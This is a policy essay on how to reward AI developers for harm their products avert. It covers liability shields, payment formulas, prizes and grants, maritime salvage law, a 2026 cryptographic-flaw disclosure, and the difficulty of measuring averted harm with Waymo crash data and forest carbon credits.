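The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield in 2025. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but victims could have rebutted this with evidence. Legislators later removed that presumption too. The version in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) provided for published safety standards, and failing to meet them would not by itself have made anyone liable. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, and the official summary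 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentions any protection from lawsuits. A state agency has until 2028 to act on choosing and regulating the organisations that will assess AI systems.

Fathom has promoted the idea elsewhere, and told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it expected bills in several states to offer certified companies some protection from liability. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders only a study of such certifiers. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot programme. These arrangements may not last, since the draft US Senate bill on catastrophic risks would, according to Stan, override state AI laws.

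Some supporters of limited liability don't want certification. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, calls audits and certificates weak proxies for harm and worries that small companies can't afford them. It would rather cap damages and bar lawsuits filed too long after a product's release, and it cites the vaccine law as one of its models. But its proposal leaves out that law's levy and compensation fund, so victims would bear any losses above the caps.

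Another, more promising suggestion from a16z is to give developers legal protection for promptly reporting failures to the government. If the protection covered only the report, developers would still be liable for the harm a failure caused, but reporting it wouldn't increase their liability. This would weaken one reason for companies not to look for problems in their own products.

### What developers would have to prove

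None of these AI proposals requires a developer to show that its product averts harm. The RISE Act requires disclosure, SB 3444 required a safety plan and a report, and the original SB 813 required care and good practice. SB 813 would have had certifiers report any benefits to society they found during audits, but a developer's protection would not have depended on those benefits.

The SAFETY Act shows that a legislature can require more. If a similar law covered AI, the driving service could apply by showing that it would prevent ten injuries a year and would not open without protection. If officials capped its damages at $900,000 a year, it would make $100,000 and open. But it would owe $900,000 whether it injured two people or one, so it still wouldn't buy the sensor. And although it had proved that it would prevent $10 million in harm, the cap would save it only $1.1 million, because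 it would have owed only $2 million without the cap.

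## Paying developers for the harm they prevent

A liability shield is worth at most the damages a company would otherwise owe. So a government that wants to reward the AI driving service for the $10 million in injuries it averts each year has to pay the company or find someone else who will.

### The basic formula

The simplest scheme is

payment = rate × (baseline harm − observed harm).

In the taxi example, the baseline is 10 injuries a year. Suppose the city pays the company $1 million for each injury below that baseline, and counts every bystander hit by any taxi, AI or not. If it counts 2 injuries, it pays $8 million. If the company also has to pay damages to those 2 victims, each injury costs it $2 million, half in damages and half in lost payment. The company would then spend up to $2 million to prevent an injury that does $1 million of harm.

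| Scheme | Payment | Damages | Developer's result | What one more injury costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability and no payment | $0 | $2 million | −$1 million | $1 million |
| Full liability and payment for 8 injuries | $8 million | $2 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| No liability and payment for 8 injuries | $8 million | $0 | $9 million | $1 million |
| Full liability and payment for 10 injuries | $10 million | $2 million | $9 million | $1 million |

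The last two schemes both make the developer's result equal society's gain. But without liability, the two victims get nothing, and a company whose service injured more than 10 people would lose nothing more for further injuries unless it had to pay the city. It is better to keep lawsuits for the harm the company causes and leave that harm out of the formula.

Full liability with full payment corrects all of the company's decisions in the example. The company opens the service and still buys the $600,000 sensor, which saves it $1 million in damages. If the baseline includes injuries from other people's vehicles, the company also installs the $600,000 alarm, which now earns $1 million. Expanding to the suburb would have lost $100,000 and now makes $1.9 million.

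The city could pay much less and still get the service. At $100,000 per averted injury, the company would earn $1 million from the service, enough to break even. But the alarm would earn only $100,000, so the company would leave it out. The city would do better to pay the full $1 million per injury, but only for injuries averted after the first eight. The company would then earn $2 million from the service and would open it. The alarm would add $1 million and the suburb $2 million, so the company would choose both, and the city would pay $5 million instead of $13 million. The city has to know roughly what the service costs to run, however, because the company will stay out if the threshold is too high.

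### Who could pay

The pedestrians gain most, but billing a million people a few dollars each is impractical. Insurers are easier to find. Suppose they cover 30% of the losses of people injured by taxis. The driving service would then save insurers $3 million a year, more than the $1 million it needs to break even.

If five insurers share the market equally, however, each saves only $600,000, so none would pay the $1 million alone. Any two could afford it together, but each would rather leave it to the others. Even all five together would offer at most $300,000 per averted injury, which is enough to open the service but not to pay for the alarm.

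A government can pay developers for the whole benefit, but the taxes that fund the payment do some harm to the economy. If raising $1 costs the economy $1.20, a $10 million payment wastes $2 million. That waste is worth accepting for a service that leaves society $9 million better off, but it is a good reason not to pay $10 million when $2 million would be enough.

### Prizes, purchases, grants and bounties

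Payment for results requires someone to estimate harm that didn't happen. The alternatives pay for things that are easier to observe.

| Payment | What the payer observes | When it pays | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for results | Harm compared with a baseline | After the harm would have occurred | The developer |
| Prize | Performance in a contest | After the contest, or in stages | Mostly the contestants |
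| Purchase commitment | Whether a product passes an agreed test | On delivery | The developer until the product passes, then the buyer |
| Research grant | A proposal | Before or during the work | The funder |
| Bug bounty | A report of a real flaw in software | After checking the report | The person looking for flaws |

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. A city might promise to buy 5,000 pedestrian alarms at $200 each from the first company whose alarm works in nine tests out of ten. If no alarm passes, the city pays nothing. But if one passes and pedestrians then learn to ignore it, the city has spent $1 million and prevented no harm.

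Suppose a research project costs $2 million and has a one in five chance of working. A prize has to be worth at least $10 million to attract anyone, and a small company might go bankrupt before winning it. Funding five such projects with grants also costs $10 million for one success on average, but the researchers don't bear the financial risk of failure. Grants work well when the funder can recognise a good project in advance, and prizes work well when it can't.

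The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, recently offered prizes for prevention. Teams built AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. A year later the top three won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and DARPA and a partner agency added $1.4 million for putting the technology to use. Teams received more than half of the roughly $24 million total before the final, which reduced their risk.

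DARPA had planted 63 flaws in the software for the final, so it knew what there was to find and needed no baseline. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, the teams supplied repairs for 11 of these, all in Java code and none in C. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time, so the contest probably averted no harm by finding it. Nobody knows how many of the others an attacker would have used.

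Each successful task cost about $152, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending on computing in the final at $359,000. DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they are, because a bounty has to cover a person's time and failed attempts, while the $152 leaves out the cost of building the systems. Besides finding flaws, the contest produced tools that defenders can keep using for free, because DARPA arranged for all seven finalists' systems to become open source. Open-source release is a sensible condition for a prize, since the public has already paid for research that rivals might otherwise copy or repeat.

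Britain has used grants to fund alignment research, which companies underfund because their rivals can use the results. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and would fund 60 projects from more than 800 applicants. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI system whose reasoning people can easily inspect. Payment for results would suit this work poorly, because no one could say how much harm it will avert, or when.

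The reviewers judged proposals on criteria such as feasibility and the team's skill. If they were wrong about all 60, the funders would bear the loss. Grants also depend on continued funding. Applications for another round were due to open in the summer, according to the announcement, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026. A researcher considering a career in alignment would reasonably care more about whether funding will continue than about the size of the first round.

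### Salvage at sea

Maritime salvage law has long paid people for averting harm. Under the *1989 International Convention on Salvage*, someone who tries to save a ship or its cargo from danger earns a reward only if the effort has a useful result. The reward can't exceed the value of the property saved. Within that limit, a tribunal considers the danger, the salvor's skill and expenses, and other factors. The owners of the ship and cargo each pay in proportion to the value of what they got back.

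The value of a rescued ship is fairly easy to establish because the ship can be sold. In practice, salvors receive a small part of that value. The International Salvage Union's *Position Paper on the 1989 Salvage Convention* (2012) gives an average of 8.12% over nearly 2,900 cases, and the average was 7% in 2025. At 8.12%, the driving service would receive $812,000 for averting $10 million in injuries and would still lose $188,000 a year.

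It probably couldn't claim even that, because the convention rewards saving property more than saving lives. People owe nothing under the convention to a salvor who saves their lives. Someone who rescues the crew can claim only a fair share of what the salvors earn for saving the ship or protecting the environment.

The property rule also worked badly for oil tankers. A burning tanker may be worth little and still threaten a whole coast, but a salvor who kept the oil off the beaches and lost the ship earned nothing. Some governments made this worse by refusing to let leaking ships into port. In 1979 coastal authorities in the Caribbean had salvors tow the tanker *Atlantic Empress* 300 miles into the Atlantic, where it exploded and sank. *The Development of Environmental Salvage* (2018) argues that the rule discouraged salvors from helping "the very ships the world wanted them to salve". The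 *Atlantic Empress* salvors didn't lose money, according to *Environmental Salvage* (de la Rue and Anderson 2012), because they received a voluntary payment, but later salvors could hardly rely on getting one.

Article 14 of the convention was the remedy. If a ship threatens serious damage to the environment, the salvor can claim

special compensation = expenses × (1 + uplift).

The uplift is zero if the salvor tried and failed to protect the environment. If the salvor succeeded at least partly, the uplift can be up to 30%, or up to 100% if the tribunal thinks that is fair. Expenses include a fair rate for the tugs and crew. The shipowner pays only the amount by which special compensation exceeds the reward for saving property.

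A case from 1992 shows how this works. The tanker *Nagasaki Spirit* collided with another ship in the Malacca Strait, spilled about 12,000 tonnes of oil and caught fire. The salvage company Semco put out the fire and eventually returned the ship to its owners. The judgment in House of Lords' *Semco Salvage v. Lancer Navigation Co* (1997) records what two arbitrators thought Semco should get, in Singapore dollars:

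| | First arbitrator | Appeal arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 7.66 million | 5.22 million |
| Expenses plus an uplift of 65% | 12.64 million | 8.61 million |
| Reward for saving property | 9.50 million | 10.75 million |
| Special compensation on top of the reward | 3.14 million | 0 |

They agreed on the uplift but disagreed about the expenses, mainly because the first arbitrator's "fair rate" for the tugs allowed for a profit. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the rate covers only costs, including the cost of keeping tugs ready, so any profit has to come from the uplift.

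By design, the formula depends only loosely, through the uplift, on how much pollution the salvor prevented. Around 1980 a working party at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, proposed paying salvors from a fund based on the pollution damages the shipowner would otherwise have owed. The shipowners' liability insurers, who would have had to pay, called this unworkable. According to de la Rue and Anderson, a tribunal would have had to decide how much oil would have escaped, what losses it would have caused, whether the owner would have been liable for them, and whether the owner could have recovered some of the money from another ship. The insurers offered instead to cover salvors' expenses, even when the work failed, and the convention later adopted a version of that offer.

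Anderson works for one of these insurers, and they had an obvious interest in a cheaper scheme. But their objection was a good one, because a salvor can show its bills for tugs and fuel, while everyone has to guess about a spill that didn't happen. The history is also mildly encouraging about insurers as payers. Property and liability insurers signed an agreement in 1980 on how to divide the new costs, so payers can sometimes overcome free-riding when they are few and well organised.

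Even expenses proved slow and costly to assess, so the industry wrote its own contract clause, SCOPIC, which pays salvors at fixed rates plus 25%. The bill can still be large. After the container ship *Rena* ran aground off New Zealand in 2011, de la Rue and Anderson expected SCOPIC expenses of about $95 million.

Salvors complain that they get the same 25% whether they save a coastline or not. In 2012 their union proposed a separate environmental award based on how much damage the salvor prevented, capped according to the ship's size. Cruise Industry News' *Environmental Salvage Challenged* (2012) reports that the main shipowners' association opposed the award and thought salvors already did well enough. According to the International Salvage Union's *ISU salvage industry statistics 2025*, salvors earned only $1.2 million under SCOPIC in 2025, although they helped ships carrying nearly 3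 million tonnes of potential pollutants. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those ships would probably not have spilled everything they carried, and salvors earned about $144 million from emergency work as a whole.

Paying an AI developer its expenses plus 30% would be simple but crude. The developer would receive $780,000 for the $600,000 pedestrian alarm, whether the alarm spared one bystander or five. If a $900,000 alarm did the same job, the developer would make $270,000 on it instead of $180,000, so it would prefer the more expensive one. A fixed price per alarm would remove that incentive.

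### How rewards can go wrong

A company can earn a reward for fixing a hazard it created. Suppose the company behind the voice-cloning tool, which helps fraudsters steal $6 million a year, builds a detector that stops $4 million of the fraud. If the reward is measured against last year's fraud, the company collects $4 million, although people still lose $2 million more than if the company had never existed. It would collect more if its cloning tool were more dangerous.

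The salvage convention deals with this by letting tribunals reduce or refuse payment when the salvor's own fault made the rescue necessary. Ownership doesn't matter, so a salvor can claim for saving a ship that belongs to its parent company. Fault is a weaker test for AI, because a developer may create a hazard while taking all the care a court would require. A safer baseline would be the harm that would have occurred without any of the company's products. In the example, that harm is zero, so the company gets nothing for its detector.

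Being this strict leaves the company with no financial reason to build the detector if nobody can trace the fraud to the cloning tool, because then it owes no damages either. Paying only what the detector cost would be a reasonable compromise, since the company wouldn't lose money by fixing the problem or profit from having created it.

Rewards also encourage threats to withhold help. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, some people claimed that a tug had held back while the two sides haggled over terms. An American court cleared the salvors six years later, but the accusation helped persuade governments to rewrite the law. The convention now lets courts change a contract if someone agreed to unfair terms because of the danger. An AI company that found a flaw in a hospital's software could put the hospital in a similar position by withholding the details until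 the hospital paid.

A published rate leaves less to negotiate. A government could also require companies to report dangerous flaws first and claim payment afterwards, much as ships' masters must help people in danger of being lost at sea. Under the salvage convention, a salvor who ignores the owner's reasonable refusal of help receives nothing. The same rule would stop someone from breaking into a bank's network and then charging the bank for the work.

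A salvor earns no reward for work already owed under an earlier contract. A similar rule for AI would exclude precautions that the law or a customer's contract already requires. Excluding work that a company would have done anyway for profit is much harder. If taxi operators already paid for half of the injuries they cause, the driving service would earn $4 million a year without a reward, and a $5 million payment for the other half wouldn't affect whether it opened. But a city that paid only unprofitable companies would give every company a reason to look unprofitable. Paying only for injuries averted beyond a threshold partly avoids this problem, because the money goes mainly to additions like the alarm.

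The public cost can also grow in ways that are hard to reverse. At $10 million a year, the city would spend $200 million over 20 years, long after most residents had forgotten the taxis. Capping payment at the company's shortfall plus 30% would reduce the yearly bill to $1.3 million. The company would then lose its reason to avert more harm than the minimum that qualified, so a cap makes most sense where the city can't measure the harm very well in the first place. (Companies would also have an incentive to inflate the baseline, which the next section discusses.)

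### A reward for finding flaws in cryptography?

A disclosure in December 2026 raises several of these problems. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the encryption methods. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping their own methods secret. They had planned to switch their own systems to newer standards, which don't have these weaknesses, in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

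Three days earlier, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies had said that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told the operators of its most sensitive networks to switch faster.

The companies didn't create the flaws, so a rule against paying for self-created hazards might seem not to apply. But the same technology that found the flaws could help attackers find and exploit them. How much harm the disclosure averted depends on which AI models the baseline includes. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion in damage if it came before most organisations had switched, and that the disclosure lowers the chance of one to 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

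| Baseline | Chance of an attack in the baseline | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI models exist, but nobody discloses the flaws | 20% | $1.5 billion |
| Only other companies' models exist | 12% | $700 million |
| No AI models can find such flaws | 2% | −$300 million |

Using the first baseline would reward the two companies for reducing a danger that their own models helped create. Using the last would hold them responsible for everyone's progress in AI, although American labs are not the only ones developing it, as the companies note in their statement. The middle baseline is right in principle because it measures what these two companies changed, but it is the hardest to estimate because it requires knowing what their rivals could have found and when.

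Splitting the reward would also be awkward. Each company found weaknesses on its own. If they found the same ones, the government would have learned of them even if one company had kept quiet. Neither disclosure would then have made much difference given the other, although the two together may have made a great deal, and the companies would have to share one payment.

Much of the credit also belongs to other people. Disclosure protects nobody until banks, hospitals and software companies replace their encryption, and they will pay for that themselves. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed switch will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down. Any such damage should be subtracted from the reward. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, the companies told it nothing new, and the benefit came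 from the public warning that followed.

Under these conditions, a payment based on expenses looks much fairer than one based on averted harm. If the companies had spent $20 million on the tests, they would receive $26 million under the Article 14 formula with a 30% uplift, and $40 million at most. Nobody would have to choose between the figures of $1.5 billion and minus $300 million. The government could make payment conditional on prompt private reporting, tight control of the findings, and safeguards that stop the companies' other models from repeating the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already doing these things, and their statement does not mention a reward.

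They also had good reasons to report the flaws for free, since their own systems need protecting. Paying them now wouldn't change this disclosure. It could only encourage companies to look for more flaws, and people disagree about whether they should. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But spies could steal any new flaws the companies find. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and that it wanted security clearances and a "first look" at the findings of any future work. If the government lets the research resume on those terms, a grant for approved projects would be a better fit than a bounty for each flaw, because a bounty would encourage the companies to produce as many dangerous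 secrets as they could.

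## Measuring harm that did not happen

The taxi example takes it for granted that human-driven taxis would have injured ten bystanders. A city that paid the driving service for preventing those injuries would have to estimate the number, and any mistake would go straight into the bill. A simple estimate has five inputs:

credit = exposure × (baseline rate − observed rate) × causal share × money value.

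Exposure is how much of the risky activity took place, here measured in miles. The causal share is the part of the improvement that the service itself brought about, rather than, say, a new speed limit. Suppose the service drives 10 million miles a year. Taxis would have injured one bystander per million miles, the AI cars injure 0.2, the service deserves all the credit for the difference, and each injury costs $1 million. The credit is $8 million. (If the company also pays damages for the two injuries it causes, the city should pay for all ten.)

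| Mistake | Credit | Error in the credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | 0% |
| Exposure 20% too high | $9.6 million | +20% |
| Baseline rate 20% too high | $10 million | +25% |
| Observed rate 20% too low | $8.4 million | +5% |
| Causal share 20% too low | $6.4 million | −20% |
| Money value 20% too high | $9.6 million | +20% |

The baseline matters most, and errors in it distort the credit more when the product averts less harm. If the AI cars were only 10% safer than the taxis, the correct credit would be $1 million, and overestimating the baseline by the same 20% would triple it. If the cars were no safer at all, the company would receive a $2 million credit despite averting no harm.

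### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are probably the easiest AI product to assess, because crashes are fairly common and police keep records of them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

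| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crashes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The injury figure includes 87 fewer crashes that hurt pedestrians, a 93% reduction. The figure for serious injuries compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone.

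Waymo's own researchers made these comparisons, although they used public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to anyone, so the IIHS researchers read 736 crash descriptions from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (68% to 89%).

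The two analyses give almost the same percentage of injury crashes averted but very different numbers of crashes averted, and a prevention credit pays by the number. The table applies both sets of rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with a hypothetical payment of $100,000 per crash.

| Source of the rates | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Crashes averted | Credit |
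|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | 841 | $84 million |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | 328 | $33 million |

Some of the gap comes from the different years and mix of cities. Waymo also assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half, and it gives more weight to the dense neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from whole urban areas and made neither adjustment. For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human rate is 6.71 and theirs is 1.27. Both choices are defensible, but a city that pays for averted harm has to pick one to calculate the payment.

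The independent study found a much smaller benefit in San Francisco, where Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% below the human rate, compared with 76% in Phoenix, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the difference may simply reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but the sample was small.

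### Compared with whom?

Where and when a car drives can change the baseline as much as who is driving it. Human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A company paid for doing better than that average would have a reason to expand in Boston, where it would save fewer lives.

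Waymo's cars also do about four times as much of their driving overnight as the average person does, and crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are several times higher than usual. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), a Waymo study covering 127 million miles, estimates that people driving at the same places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected of those drivers (confidence interval 77% to 88%). That is 359 fewer crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

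The adjustment is sensible if Waymo's night-time passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, some of them drunk. But if they would have taken an ordinary taxi with a sober driver, the adjustment credits Waymo with preventing crashes that would not have happened. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing it with taxis across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

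Other baselines make less difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. A baseline of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter still, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* attributes much of the public argument over driverless cars to the industry, its critics and regulators each using a different standard.

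A credit for protecting third parties raises another problem, because Waymo's cars are often empty. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside when they crashed. Having no passengers to injure reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

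This doesn't explain away Waymo's results, because airbags also go off in empty cars and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. A city that wanted to pay only for harm averted to bystanders could count only injured pedestrians and cyclists, but it would have very little independent evidence. Teoh and colleagues found one reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62% below to 269% above.

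Exposure should include only the miles people would otherwise have driven, which cars' mileage records don't show. Suppose that only 60% of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, and the rest were extra empty trips or journeys people would have made by train. At Waymo's rates for human drivers, people would have had 614 injury crashes instead of 1,023. Waymo's cars still had about 182, so the number averted would fall from 841 to 432.

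### Who keeps the records

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for most of the industry. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require standard monthly reports, which would be essential if payments to developers depended on them.

Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with data on which parts of the cars had touched. The contact data showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Many descriptions also left out basic facts. In 46% of crashes where the report named a police agency, the model found no sign in the description that police were involved and classed the crash as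 too minor to report.

These companies were not being paid for averted harm, but an operator that was would have good reason to describe a crash as a harmless bump. Jang's approach offers a partial check because it compares the kinds of crashes rather than their number, so it doesn't need mileage data. Under every definition Jang tried, single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This is consistent with better driving, but a city couldn't use it to work out how many averted crashes to pay for.

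### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that death rate, its chance of completing *n* miles without a death would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ.

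A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without killing anyone. If a fleet does so, we can therefore be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. With one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

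Showing that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers is easier than measuring how safe they are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The death rate of safer cars is harder to measure, because if they killed half as many people per mile, it would take twice as many miles to observe 96 deaths.

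Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the calculation requires a record with no deaths and uses a national death rate. Where the death rate is a third of that, the required distance would be about 825 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough in its cities to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

Small fleets have the same problem with serious injuries. Waymo estimates that a typical driver would have been in about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than that driver would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance.

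If a city paid for averted deaths, the payments would depend mostly on chance. At the national rate, human drivers covering the driving service's 10 million miles a year would kill someone about once in nine years, so a fleet that was no safer would cause no deaths in nine years out of ten. A city would do better to pay for averted injuries and assume that deaths fall in proportion. That assumption could be wrong if the cars avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed badly at high speed.

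### Chatbots and rare disasters

Every input is less certain for a chatbot. Exposure could be counted in messages, conversations or people, and one person may write to the chatbot every day for months. The baseline depends on whether a distressed user would otherwise have called a friend, tried another chatbot or talked to nobody. The company usually doesn't learn what happened after the conversation ended. People who confide in chatbots may also differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups could make the product look much better or worse than it is.

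A randomised trial could deal with those differences, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that one in 1,000 distressed users would attempt suicide within a year, and that a better chatbot would lower this by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and they would have to find out who had attempted suicide. A large AI company has enough users for such a trial, but tracking them through their hospital records might be intrusive enough to stop them from confiding in the chatbot.

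Averted harm is even harder to measure for rare disasters, because there may be no events to count. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% averts $500 million in expected harm every year. But ten years without a disaster would be 90% likely without the measure and 95% likely with it, so a decade without one is almost no evidence that the measure works. By the reasoning in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it would take about 300 disaster-free years to show that the yearly risk was below 1%, and AI systems change far too quickly to build up such a record.

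The credit would have to be based on a forecast. If experts agreed that the measure halved the risk but put the original risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the yearly credit could be anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion. Data on smaller incidents can narrow this range a little, just as road injuries can help estimate the risk of road deaths. If AI agents break into ten company networks a year and a safeguard cuts that to two, the safeguard probably also reduces the chance of a much worse break-in. But nobody knows whether it reduces that chance by 80%, and the worst disasters may have causes that never produce small incidents.

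### Dividing the credit

Even a perfect estimate of the total harm averted wouldn't show whom to pay. Suppose two AI systems guard a network, and either one alone would have stopped an attack that would have done $10 million in damage. Under a but-for test, a system gets credit only if the harm would have happened without it. Neither system qualifies, because the other would have stopped the attack. Paying both developers in full would cost $20 million.

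A Shapley split, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both results. It credits each system with the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. The first system to arrive adds $10 million and the second adds nothing, so each averages $5 million. If stopping the attack required both systems, the but-for test would credit each with the full $10 million, while the Shapley split would still give each $5 million.

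Shapley splits always add up to the total value of the harm averted, but they can still encourage waste. If each system costs $4 million, installing one leaves society $6 million better off. A second company could then install its own, collect $5 million and make a $1 million profit, even though its system prevented no additional harm. Society's gain would fall to $2 million. Calculating the split also requires estimating what would have happened with every combination of systems, and with ten systems there are 1,024 combinations.

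Road crashes show how easily a government could pay twice for the same averted harm. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes, because its own records also count vehicles, and this makes the comparison with human drivers fair. But the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. If several companies together prevented all of those crashes, and each company was paid for each of its vehicles that would otherwise have crashed, the government would pay for each crash almost twice on average.

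Timing matters as much as the number of systems. If a rival would have released the same driving service six months later, the first company has averted only six months of taxi injuries, worth $5 million. A city that ignored the rival and rewarded the company for ten years of averted injuries would pay it $100 million. If an AI developer's competitors are close behind, most of the harm its product averts might have been averted without it.

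But applying that rule strictly can be self-defeating. Suppose the service costs $8 million to develop and fares cover only its running costs. If both companies expect a $5 million credit for arriving six months early, neither will develop it, so there is no longer a rival that would have arrived six months later. The baseline has to describe what rivals would do without the credit, which nobody can observe once a credit is on offer.

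### What happened when baselines were worth money

Forest carbon credits are the clearest warning about the difficulty of measuring harm that did not happen. The owner of a forest protection project estimates how much forest people would otherwise have cut down, then sells a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project is supposed to keep out of the air. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) examined 26 projects in six countries, comparing each with unprotected areas where deforestation had previously followed a similar path.

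Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough published data, their own baselines implied 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million, about 6%, matched real reductions. At $10 a credit, buyers of all 89 million would have paid about $165 for each tonne of emissions actually avoided.

One cause was that baselines projected past deforestation into the future. In an earlier study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and colleagues found that many baselines used data from years before Brazil's government sharply reduced deforestation across the region. The projects were claiming credit for the effects of a national policy, so they misjudged their causal share as well as the baseline. Project developers could also choose among approved methods, and had little reason to choose one that gave them fewer credits to sell.

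Mitchard and colleagues (2023) disputed these findings, criticising the comparison areas and the forest data. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) looked at 40 projects and found 47% less deforestation in the first five years than on similar unprotected land. The earlier findings and this result could both be roughly right. A project that cuts deforestation from 2 hectares to 1 has halved it, but if its baseline was 17 hectares, it has claimed credit for saving 16 hectares when it saved 1.

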